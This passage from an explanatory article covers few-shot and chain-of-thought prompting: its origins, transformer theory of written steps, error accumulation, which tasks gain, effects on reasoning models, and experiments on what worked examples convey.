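# Few-shot examples and chain-of-thought prompting for multi-step reasoning: when they help and when longer prompts hurt

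## Few-shot and step-by-step prompts: terms and origins

Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought prompting are two ways of writing the input, or prompt, for a large language model. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question. A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write intermediate steps before its final answer. One prompt can do both, and neither technique changes the model itself. Researchers introduced them between 2020 and 2022 and found large gains on multi-step problems, such as arithmetic word problems. Results on newer models are mixed. Examples often don't help and sometimes lower accuracy, and they always make the prompt longer, which is a drawback in itself.

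### How a language model reads a prompt

A language model works on tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. The simplest rule, called greedy decoding, is to always pick the most probable token.

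Most current language models descend from the transformer, a network design first described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. Its central operation is attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In matrix form:

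Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that converts scores into weights. When the network generates text, each token can draw on the tokens before it, but a mask blocks those that come after. Examples placed before a question therefore affect how the model processes the question. Each step the model writes likewise becomes input for every token that follows, which is, in brief, why written steps can help. Each attention layer compares tokens in pairs, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

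The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including both prompt and output. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made few-shot prompting popular, had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 short examples. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used prompts of up to 131,000 tokens in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. Examples that show their steps are much longer than those that give only the answer. In that paper, a worked geometry problem could be about 30 times as long as an example from BANKING77, a set of short banking queries to classify.

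### One question as four prompts

A library has 40 chairs. Staff remove 12 and then bring in 3 stacks of 5. How many chairs are there now? The answer is 43. The table shows this problem written as four prompts, with a single example where a real few-shot prompt would have several.

| Form | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answer | Question: A library has 40 chairs. Staff remove 12 and then bring in 3 stacks of 5. How many chairs are there now? Answer: The answer is |
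| Zero-shot, step-by-step instruction | Question: A library has 40 chairs. Staff remove 12 and then bring in 3 stacks of 5. How many chairs are there now? Answer: Let's think step by step. |
| Few-shot, answers only | Question: A baker makes 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 10 more. How many rolls are there now? Answer: The answer is 19. Question: A library has 40 chairs. Staff remove 12 and then bring in 3 stacks of 5. How many chairs are there now? Answer: |
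| Few-shot, worked examples | Question: A baker makes 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 10 more. How many rolls are there now? Answer: After the sale there are 24 − 15 = 9 rolls. With 10 more there are 9 + 10 = 19. The answer is 19. Question: A library has 40 chairs. Staff remove 12 and then bring in 3 stacks of 5. How many chairs are there now? Answer: |

The first and third prompts require direct answering, so the model has to produce 43 with no written working. The second and fourth encourage a chain of thought, which is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Here the steps are 40 − 12 = 28, then 3 × 5 = 15, then 28 + 15 = 43. An example is a solved question with its answer (papers also say exemplar, demonstration or shot), and a worked example also shows the steps. Zero-shot means no examples, few-shot means a handful, and many-shot means dozens or more.

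*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compares these same four forms. In the second, the prompt doesn't specify how the output should end, so the answer may appear anywhere in it. Kojima and colleagues first ran the model to get the steps, then ran it again on the question and steps together, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Examples that all end in "The answer is" make the second run unnecessary. Finding the final answer in the output is called answer extraction, and errors in it can be mistaken for reasoning errors.

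Chung and colleagues write the few-shot prompt with answers only as

y′ = LLM(x′ | (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ))

where x′ is the new question, y′ the model's answer, and each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) an example question with its answer. The bar reads "given". With worked examples, each pair becomes a triple that includes a reasoning chain C, and the model produces a chain of its own:

(C′, y′) = LLM(x′ | (x₁, C₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, Cₙ, yₙ))

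The examples form an ordered list, so shuffling them changes the prompt. In the zero-shot case the list is empty, and a chain C′ has to come from an instruction or from the model's training. LLM stands for the same fixed model throughout. In-context learning means adapting to a task from material in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

### Where the techniques came from

Before 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put examples in the prompt instead. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples (zero-shot), 68.0% with one (one-shot) and 71.2% with a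 few dozen (few-shot). The few-shot score matched or beat those of fine-tuned models that also answered without looking anything up. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models grew. Brown and colleagues pointed out that an instruction without examples can be unfairly hard to follow, since it may not make clear what form the answer should take. They left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

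Few-shot prompts with bare answers helped much less on problems with several steps than on trivia, which mostly needs recall. Early evidence on whether writing out the steps helped was mixed. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. It solved 20.6% when it wrote out a solution first and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer. But in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found that on harder competition problems, models that generated their own solutions before answering did worse than models that answered at once. Huang and Chang's survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), also lists "scratchpads", the intermediate computations that models wrote while working through computer programs,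 among the forerunners of chain-of-thought prompting.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the reasoning steps in the prompt instead of the training data. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of word problems. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer, but when the same example also showed its steps, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, worked examples raised accuracy on the grade-school problems of Cobbe and colleagues from 17.9% to 56.9%. Only models of around 100 billion parameters gained, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than with ordinary few-shot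 prompts.

Wei and colleagues had not reported a zero-shot baseline, and this is the gap that Kojima and colleagues filled. They dropped the examples and put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, the same phrase for every kind of task. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, that phrase alone took accuracy on the grade-school problems from 10.4% to 40.7%. Their results for all four prompt forms, using the eight examples from Wei and colleagues, were:

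| | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples | 15.6% | 48.7% |

Writing out steps raised the score by 30 points without examples and 33 with them. Adding examples raised it by 5 points when they showed only answers and 8 when they showed steps. Much of what looked like a benefit of examples in early 2022 therefore came, on this model and test, from getting the model to write out steps. The few-shot figures come from a single run with one fixed set of examples, so the smaller differences are less reliable than the larger ones. The step-by-step instruction alone produced a similar gain on PaLM, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

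### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

These founding results come from different kinds of model. PaLM and the version of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues used were base models, trained only to continue text. A base model given only a question may continue with more questions, and examples show it what kind of text should come next. The model text-davinci-002 was instruction-tuned, meaning it was trained further to follow instructions, so a plain request works better with it than with a base model.

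Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. The tokens it writes in this thinking phase are called thinking tokens. Chung and colleagues, for example, class DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Qwen3 as reasoning models, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 as instruction-tuned models without a thinking phase.

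Some models can run with or without a thinking phase, which allows a direct comparison. On the company Vals AI's leaderboard for *AIME*, a competition mathematics exam, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.42% with thinking on, using about 17,700 tokens per question, and 76.88% with it off, using about 1,300. Vals AI's prompt asked every model to reason step by step, so the lower score already includes the benefit of an instruction like Kojima's. A thinking phase evidently does more than that instruction, and a result about prompts for one kind of model may not apply to another.

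### The tests and their current standing

Most of the evidence on prompting comes from five tests:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Many studies use a subset of 500, called MATH-500.
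- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a real exam for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and the median entrant gets four to six right.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level, chosen because experts got them right and most skilled non-experts did not.
- MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. It comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues.

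Old scores on these tests are a poor guide to what models can do now. In 2021 the best model scored 6.9% on MATH, and Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that reaching 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters, which they called impractical. GPT-5 at its high setting has scored 99.4% on the *MATH-500 Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. It scored 96.0% on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, so differences between the testers' set-ups now affect scores about as much as the few problems left to solve. The best AIME score at Vals AI was 98.13% in April 2026.

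Models took longer to reach high scores on GPQA Diamond. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark was released, and experts scored 65% on the full set of 448 questions, which includes the Diamond subset. By September 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45%. Vals AI has stopped running all three tests on new models.

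GSM8K is far easier than any of these and can also be treated as solved, although models still don't get every question right. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that just under 2% of its problems contain serious errors, which makes scores near the top hard to compare. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions one GSM8K problem that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong. The problem is something of a trick question, and people get it wrong too.

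The clearest sign for MMLU is that by 2024 researchers had replaced it with a harder version, MMLU-Pro. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) says MMLU-Pro removes questions that are easy for most models and offers ten options instead of four. On the original MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% with five examples per subject and about 37.7% with none, against an estimated 89.8% for experts.

This limits what the tests can show about prompts. A model that already solves 98% of a test can gain at most two percentage points, so worked examples could hardly show a benefit even if they had one, but they could still lower the score a lot. The large gains of 2022 came from models that failed most of the questions.

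## What writing out steps does, and which tasks it helps

A transformer passes every question, easy or hard, through the same number of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layer before it, so one pass allows only as many dependent operations as there are layers, up to a constant factor. If the model has to answer immediately, it must do all its working in that one pass.

Writing out steps gets round the limit because the whole stack runs again for every new token and can draw on the earlier ones. In the library problem, once the model has written 40 − 12 = 28, it can look up the 28 through attention instead of working it out again while it multiplies 3 by 5. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a network's fixed depth limits how many operations can build on one another when it writes no steps.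 Writing T steps can raise that number to T, and T can grow with the problem.

Not every long problem requires writing out steps. To check whether a list of a thousand digits has more ones than zeros, a network can process all the digits at once and take an average. Tracking five cups through a thousand shuffles is harder because the final position depends on every shuffle in order, and nobody knows how to compute it in a fixed number of parallel rounds that works for any number of shuffles.

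### What transformers can compute with and without steps

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length n. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. P includes everything in TC⁰, and theorists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved that. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the known results, and the main ones are these:

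| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything computable in linear time, nothing beyond quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The rows use slightly different idealised versions of attention, but all assume that numerical precision inside the network grows with log n. The second row means that a handful of steps adds nothing in principle, so the number of steps has to grow substantially with the size of the problem to help.

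The result for P comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). Proofs of this kind have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. A transformer has no tape, so it uses the chain of thought as memory, writing tokens that record the machine's history. To find the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up the past movements of the machine's head, finds the latest step at which the head was in the same place, and reads what the machine wrote there.

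Li and colleagues proved a related result for networks with constant precision, which are closer to real models with their 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Such a transformer can compute anything a circuit of T gates can if it writes T steps, so the number of steps needed to follow the cups is proportional to the number of shuffles. They also trained transformers on four synthetic tasks. One was modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. The other three were composing permutations (the cups), squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. On these three, models without steps needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

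The theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They also concern inputs that grow without end, and a real model with dozens of layers may well have enough depth for the three operations of the library problem. Models can also gain sequential steps without writing text. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a family of questions that transformers of constant depth can solve only with a chain of thought, but that transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size can solve without one. Looped models, which *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses, add sequential steps by running the same layers repeatedly. How well ordinary models reason without written steps also varies with training. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*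 (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that base models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing anything down.

### How errors build up over a chain

Each extra step also gives the model another chance to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and the model never corrects them, a chain of n steps is right with probability pⁿ. At 98% accuracy per step, a 10-step chain is right about 82% of the time and a 50-step chain about 36%.

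| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A model needs about 99.8% accuracy on each step to get a 50-step chain right nine times out of ten, so small improvements per step matter a great deal in long chains.

Language models write coherent texts of several pages, although some researchers have used this arithmetic to predict a hard limit on them. With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token output would be right only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which recounts this prediction, attributes the models' success to grammar and context, which leave little doubt about most tokens, so that only a few key tokens carry a real risk of error. If 10 of the 100 tokens have a 1% error rate and the rest almost none, the output is right about 90% of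 the time. Models also routinely correct themselves partway through, which the formula rules out.

Dependence between errors can lower accuracy as well as raise it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) filled the earlier turns of a long task with a chosen share of mistakes and then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower than at the start, though larger models lost less. Mistakes in the history lowered it further, and using a larger model didn't help with this further drop. A model that has made errors becomes more likely to make new ones. The exception was the Qwen3 models with thinking on, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the history contained.

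Sampling several chains and taking a majority vote is a common remedy for random errors, but it can't fix a step that the model gets wrong every time. *LEAD* (2026) reports that on long puzzles made of simple steps, one consistently wrong step made success practically impossible, however good the model was at the other steps.

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed mathematically what happens when a model reasons for more steps than it saw in training. They studied a very simple attention model that learned to imitate gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate a little at each step. They found that long reasoning can fail in two ways. In error accumulation, each step adds a mistake that later steps leave in place, and the squared error grows quadratically with the number of steps. In error amplification, later steps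 magnify earlier mistakes, and the squared error grows exponentially. When the model had little context, adding more worked steps to the training data at first made long reasoning worse, and only larger amounts stabilised it.

### Broad tasks and deep tasks

Writing out steps therefore gives a model more computation but also more chances to fail. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested which effect is stronger on different kinds of problem. They built a dataset of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each statement comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They fine-tuned two versions of models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, one to write out the proof before judging the statement true or false and one to give the verdict immediately. They trained the models on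 statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

In the title, a round loaf stands for a broad, shallow task and a baguette for a narrow, deep one. Depth is the number of steps needed to prove a statement, and breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Models that wrote proofs generally did better on the two broad sets of statements, especially at larger sizes. Models that answered directly did better on the two narrow sets. Their lead reached 50 percentage points, with a 7-billion-parameter model, on the deepest set, which used variations of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two).

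This is surprising because, in theory, written steps help most on deep problems. Much of the loss came from proofs that kept going without reaching a verdict. Apart from those, the proof-writing models tended to make fewer wrong classifications than the others. The test probably matters too, because a model that only has to answer true or false can skip most of the work in the proof. Proofs of pigeonhole statements can be exponentially long, but deciding whether a group of pigeons fits into the holes open to them is a matching problem, which fast algorithms can solve.

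Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal in a smaller task that they could analyse mathematically. A one-layer transformer had to learn whether one symbol follows another in one of B separate chains, each D symbols long. When the model answered directly, its accuracy on distances longer than those in training fell in proportion to 1/B². When it first listed the symbols of a chain, its accuracy stayed flat as B grew. Longer chains, however, favoured direct answers. The longest chain the model could handle grew in proportion to the network's width when it answered directly, but only with the square root of the width when it wrote out steps, because a longer list diluted the information that decided the answer. Tong and colleagues don't claim that this explains the failures of large models, where proofs that never ended were the more obvious problem.

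All these models learned from fixed, formal proofs, whereas a reasoning model develops its own chains through reinforcement learning and writes them in ordinary language. The 50-point gap therefore doesn't show how much thinking hurts a reasoning model's performance. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that writing out every step doesn't automatically give a model an advantage on a task with many steps.

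### Which tasks gained in practice

For prompts, the best baseline from the time before reasoning models became common is Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answering, in 1,218 comparisons altogether. The average gains were:

| Type of task | Gain from written steps, in points |
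|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 (56.1% to 56.8%) |

Sprague and colleagues didn't count the last row as a success. Written steps use more computation than a direct answer, and a fair comparison would let direct answering use the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts. Several of the exceptions in the last row also turned out to involve mathematics or logic, such as a navigation test in which the model has to count paces.

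The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Writing out steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but made little or no difference on commonsense questions, language understanding and reading comprehension. Including examples in the prompt had little effect on which tasks benefited.

Writing out steps mainly helped with symbolic problems, meaning those that translate naturally into an agreed formal system such as arithmetic or first-order logic. Calculating 12 × 4 is a symbolic problem, unlike working out where on a river you could hold out a cup to catch water. Having several steps wasn't enough to produce a gain, as MuSiQue, a set of questions that require the model to connect several facts, showed no overall improvement. But scores on StrategyQA, which its makers designed to reward breaking a question into parts, improved significantly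 for 10 of the 14 models, so whether a problem is symbolic doesn't fully predict whether writing out steps will help.

MMLU mixes mathematics with other subjects, so Sprague and colleagues could compare them within a single test. They separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from written steps. On the rest, answering directly was almost as accurate as writing out steps. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, and one that appears only in the output reflects the model's approach as well as the question's subject. It also can't be used to decide in advance which questions need steps, since the model has to write its answer first. Still, the comparison shows that little of the improvement on this broad test came from outside mathematics.

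To find out why, they split problem-solving into planning and execution. Planning means turning the question into a formal specification, and execution means working through that specification to an answer. For the library problem, the plan is 40 − 12 + 3 × 5 and the execution is the arithmetic. They had models write plans as Python programs for mathematics and as logical formulas for logic problems, and then compared three ways to finish:

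- The model gave the answer straight from its plan.
- The model worked through its plan step by step.
- A Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover ran the plan.

Having a plan didn't account for most of the gain on many of the datasets and models. Strong results required the model to write out the execution as well, particularly in mathematics. Handing the plan to the external program usually worked better still, even though plans the program couldn't read were marked wrong or replaced with a random guess. Sprague and colleagues call the chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such solvers. Their result fits the theory well, since execution is the part where each result depends on the last. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, some of which may have been trained on the test questions.

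### When the task is to find the rule

Arithmetic uses rules the model has already learned. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests tasks where the model has to infer the rule from examples. Each prompt shows pairs of inputs and outputs that follow the same hidden rule, such as a change to a grid of symbols, a translation into an invented language or a function on lists of numbers. The model must then give the output for a new input. The examples contain no reasoning, and the two conditions differ only in whether the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

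Across 16 models and nine datasets, direct answering beat chain of thought by an average of 5.10 percentage points, a relative improvement of 20.42%. It beat more elaborate methods by more: 8.02 points for ReAct, which gives the model explicit guidance on how to reason, and 9.64 for tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning. The gap was widest on grids and other symbolic puzzles, so symbolic content alone doesn't guarantee a gain from chain of thought. On two datasets where the number of examples could be varied from 3 to 15, the gap grew as examples were added.

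Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that reasoning puts several hundred tokens between the examples and the answer, which might weaken the examples' influence. They had models write filler before answering, either by reciting up to eight Shakespeare sonnets or by counting down from as high as 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. They also took the reasoning a model had written, moved it in front of the examples and asked for a direct answer. That raised accuracy substantially, although not to the level of direct answering without any reasoning. The second test is more convincing because the content of the reasoning stays the same, whereas filler may distract the model as well as add distance.

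Distance alone couldn't explain the harm, because on two datasets the meaningless filler did less harm than actual reasoning. The second explanation was that models are bad at stating the rule. On two datasets with known rules, Zheng and colleagues asked six models to write down the rule, and separately gave them the correct rule to apply. The models were consistently worse at finding the rule than at applying it.

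Models also often got the right answer after stating a wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, one of the invented-language tasks, chain-of-thought prompts produced correct answers in 16.65% of cases, but models found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.32%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a model picks up patterns from examples that its written reasoning doesn't capture. They compared two kinds of correct answers: those where the written rule was wrong but direct answering also succeeded, and those where the written rule was right but direct answering failed. The first kind was 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN and 7.5 times as common on the number lists. A false rule that a model writes out becomes input for its answer and can override a pattern the model would otherwise have followed.

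Early reasoning models had the same problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.81%, against 26.46% for DeepSeek-V3 answering directly, and used about 13 times as many tokens. QwQ-32B and o1-mini did much worse, at 13.51% and 18.68%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be better at proposing and checking rules.

### When the steps apply the wrong kind of logic

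Written steps can also move a model towards the wrong standard of reasoning. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on default reasoning, which draws reasonable conclusions from rules that have exceptions. For example, if birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it's reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, and to withdraw that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. The models answered yes or no and were scored on 15 patterns of inference that experts regard as uncontroversial.

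Among the 18 models that scored above 75% without examples, an instruction to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 11.14 points on average. The standard deviation was 15.74 points, so the average hides large differences:

| Model | Direct answer | Change with written steps, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.01% | −0.33 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 93.52% | −12.62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91.36% | −16.28 |
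| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.03% | +4.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.87% | −18.77 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.24% | +17.44 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.07% | −41.52 |

Three of the 18 models (Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2) each lost more than 30 points. The other 15 lost a little under 6 points on average, and four of them gained. Losses were therefore common, but their average size depended heavily on which models the study included.

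Kirkpatrick and Sterken read through wrong answers from three of the models. Some chains treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly" and then rejected it because of the exceptions. Others required a strict deductive proof when the question asked only for a reasonable inference, or relied too heavily on statistics. Some reasoned sensibly but gave a conclusion that contradicted their reasoning. The instruction may make models overanalyze, much as deliberation can hurt people's performance on some tasks. The models may also never have properly learned the difference between default and deductive reasoning, and writing out the steps exposed this. Both explanations could be true. In either case, more computation doesn't help if the model uses it to answer a different question from the one in the prompt.

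### Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

All these comparisons depend on what the model does when nobody asks for steps. Sprague and colleagues point out that by 2024, chat models such as Llama 3.1 already wrote out their reasoning by default when given a reasoning problem. To measure direct answering, researchers had to tell them to answer immediately. Part of the measured benefit of steps therefore comes from the harm of forbidding them, so a user who adds "think step by step" to an ordinary question should expect a smaller gain than these comparisons show.

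Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested three prompts on GPQA Diamond in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt. They told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking in the first prompt, told it to think step by step in the second, and gave neither instruction in the third. Compared with the first prompt, the second raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4.4-point gain for GPT-4o-mini wasn't statistically significant. Many of the models reasoned in writing even with the third prompt, which also dropped a requirement about the answer's format that the other two included.

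An average gain can hide new errors. Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts. With written steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points on this measure, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2. The standard is demanding, because a model that gets a question right 98% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row. Writing out steps can help a model answer hard questions and still cause occasional errors on easy ones. Those errors may matter more than the gains for a task that has to work every time.

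With reasoning models the average differences were small:

| Reasoning model | Change in average accuracy with "think step by step", in points |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | +2.9 |
| o4-mini | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3 |

Responses took 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right every time also fell by 13.1 percentage points.

The effects are this small because reasoning models already write out steps without being told to. Kojima's phrase worked in 2022 because models would often give an answer at once without it, and the phrase made a chain of thought more likely. Telling a reasoning model to answer directly shortens the visible reply but generally leaves the thinking phase running, so the model produces a long chain of thought under both of the Wharton prompts. Zheng and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main experiment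 because those models could not answer directly. The instruction mostly changes the text after the thinking phase, which takes time and rarely adds new reasoning. Other parts of the prompt can still affect a reasoning model, because worked examples add content and a long prompt can shorten the thinking phase.

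## What models take from worked examples

A worked example gives a model more than a request to write out steps. It can convey four different things:

- The format of the output, such as ending with "The answer is 19".
- Which familiar task the user has in mind.
- A method the model can already carry out, such as doing one operation at a time.
- A method or facts the model lacks, such as the notation of a language it has never seen.

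In the first three cases, a short instruction can often replace an example by setting the format, naming the task or asking for steps. In the last case, the prompt has to contain information that the model didn't get from training, and examples are one way to provide it.

A higher score with examples could come from any of these, so researchers damage one part of the examples at a time and measure how far the score falls.

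### Wrong labels and invalid steps

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, but replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of computing the answer, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and most models still did clearly better than with no examples.

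Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples helped mainly by showing what the texts look like, which labels exist and the format that pairs each text with a label. Whether each text had the correct label mattered much less. However, all the tasks were classification or multiple choice, so the model didn't have to write out any reasoning steps.

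Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, ran a similar test on written steps. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, where the 6 comes from nowhere. The final answer is right in both versions. They tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems:

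| Steps in the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but on topic and in a sensible order | 39.5% |
| Numbers and wording in shuffled order | 23.1% |
| Numbers and wording from unrelated problems | 11.0% |

Examples with invalid reasoning steps produced almost three quarters of the gain that valid ones did. When the model got a new problem right, its own steps were almost always sound, so it wasn't imitating the faulty logic. But when the examples contained steps from unrelated problems, the model did tend to imitate their irrelevance. Of the 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues checked, 15 were also off topic, often about cats and dogs or passengers and buses.

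They concluded that the model had already learned in pretraining to solve such problems, and that the examples mostly got it to write steps that were relevant and in order. The changes hardly affected Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on arithmetic with written steps. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports similar results on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks. Examples with invalid steps did nearly as well there as examples with valid ones, and better than examples with only answers.

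### Recognising a task or learning one

These results fit one of the two main accounts of in-context learning. According to the recognition account, a model learns many tasks in pretraining, and examples help it identify the right one. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) traces this idea to work from 2021 that described in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. A simple version is

p(y | x, E) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) · p(t | x, E)

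where x is the new question, y the answer, E the examples, and t runs over the tasks the model knows. The examples change how much weight each task gets, but not how well the model performs it.

According to the learning account, the model infers a new rule from the examples as it processes them. Some theorists compare this to gradient descent running inside the network while the weights stay fixed.

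If a model only uses examples to recognise a task it already knows, a few should be enough, wrong labels should do little harm, and the model should fail on a rule unlike anything in its training. If it learns the task from the examples, correct labels should matter, more examples should keep helping, and it should be able to learn even an arbitrary rule.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested recognition and learning on 16 classification datasets. They used random labels to isolate recognition. To isolate learning, they replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary numbers, changed the assignment for every test question and removed all instructions. The model could then work out what a number meant only from the pairings in the examples.

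Even models with 350 million parameters beat chance when the examples had random labels, but accuracy didn't rise with model size or the number of examples. It did rise with both when the labels were arbitrary. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary labels as with normal ones.

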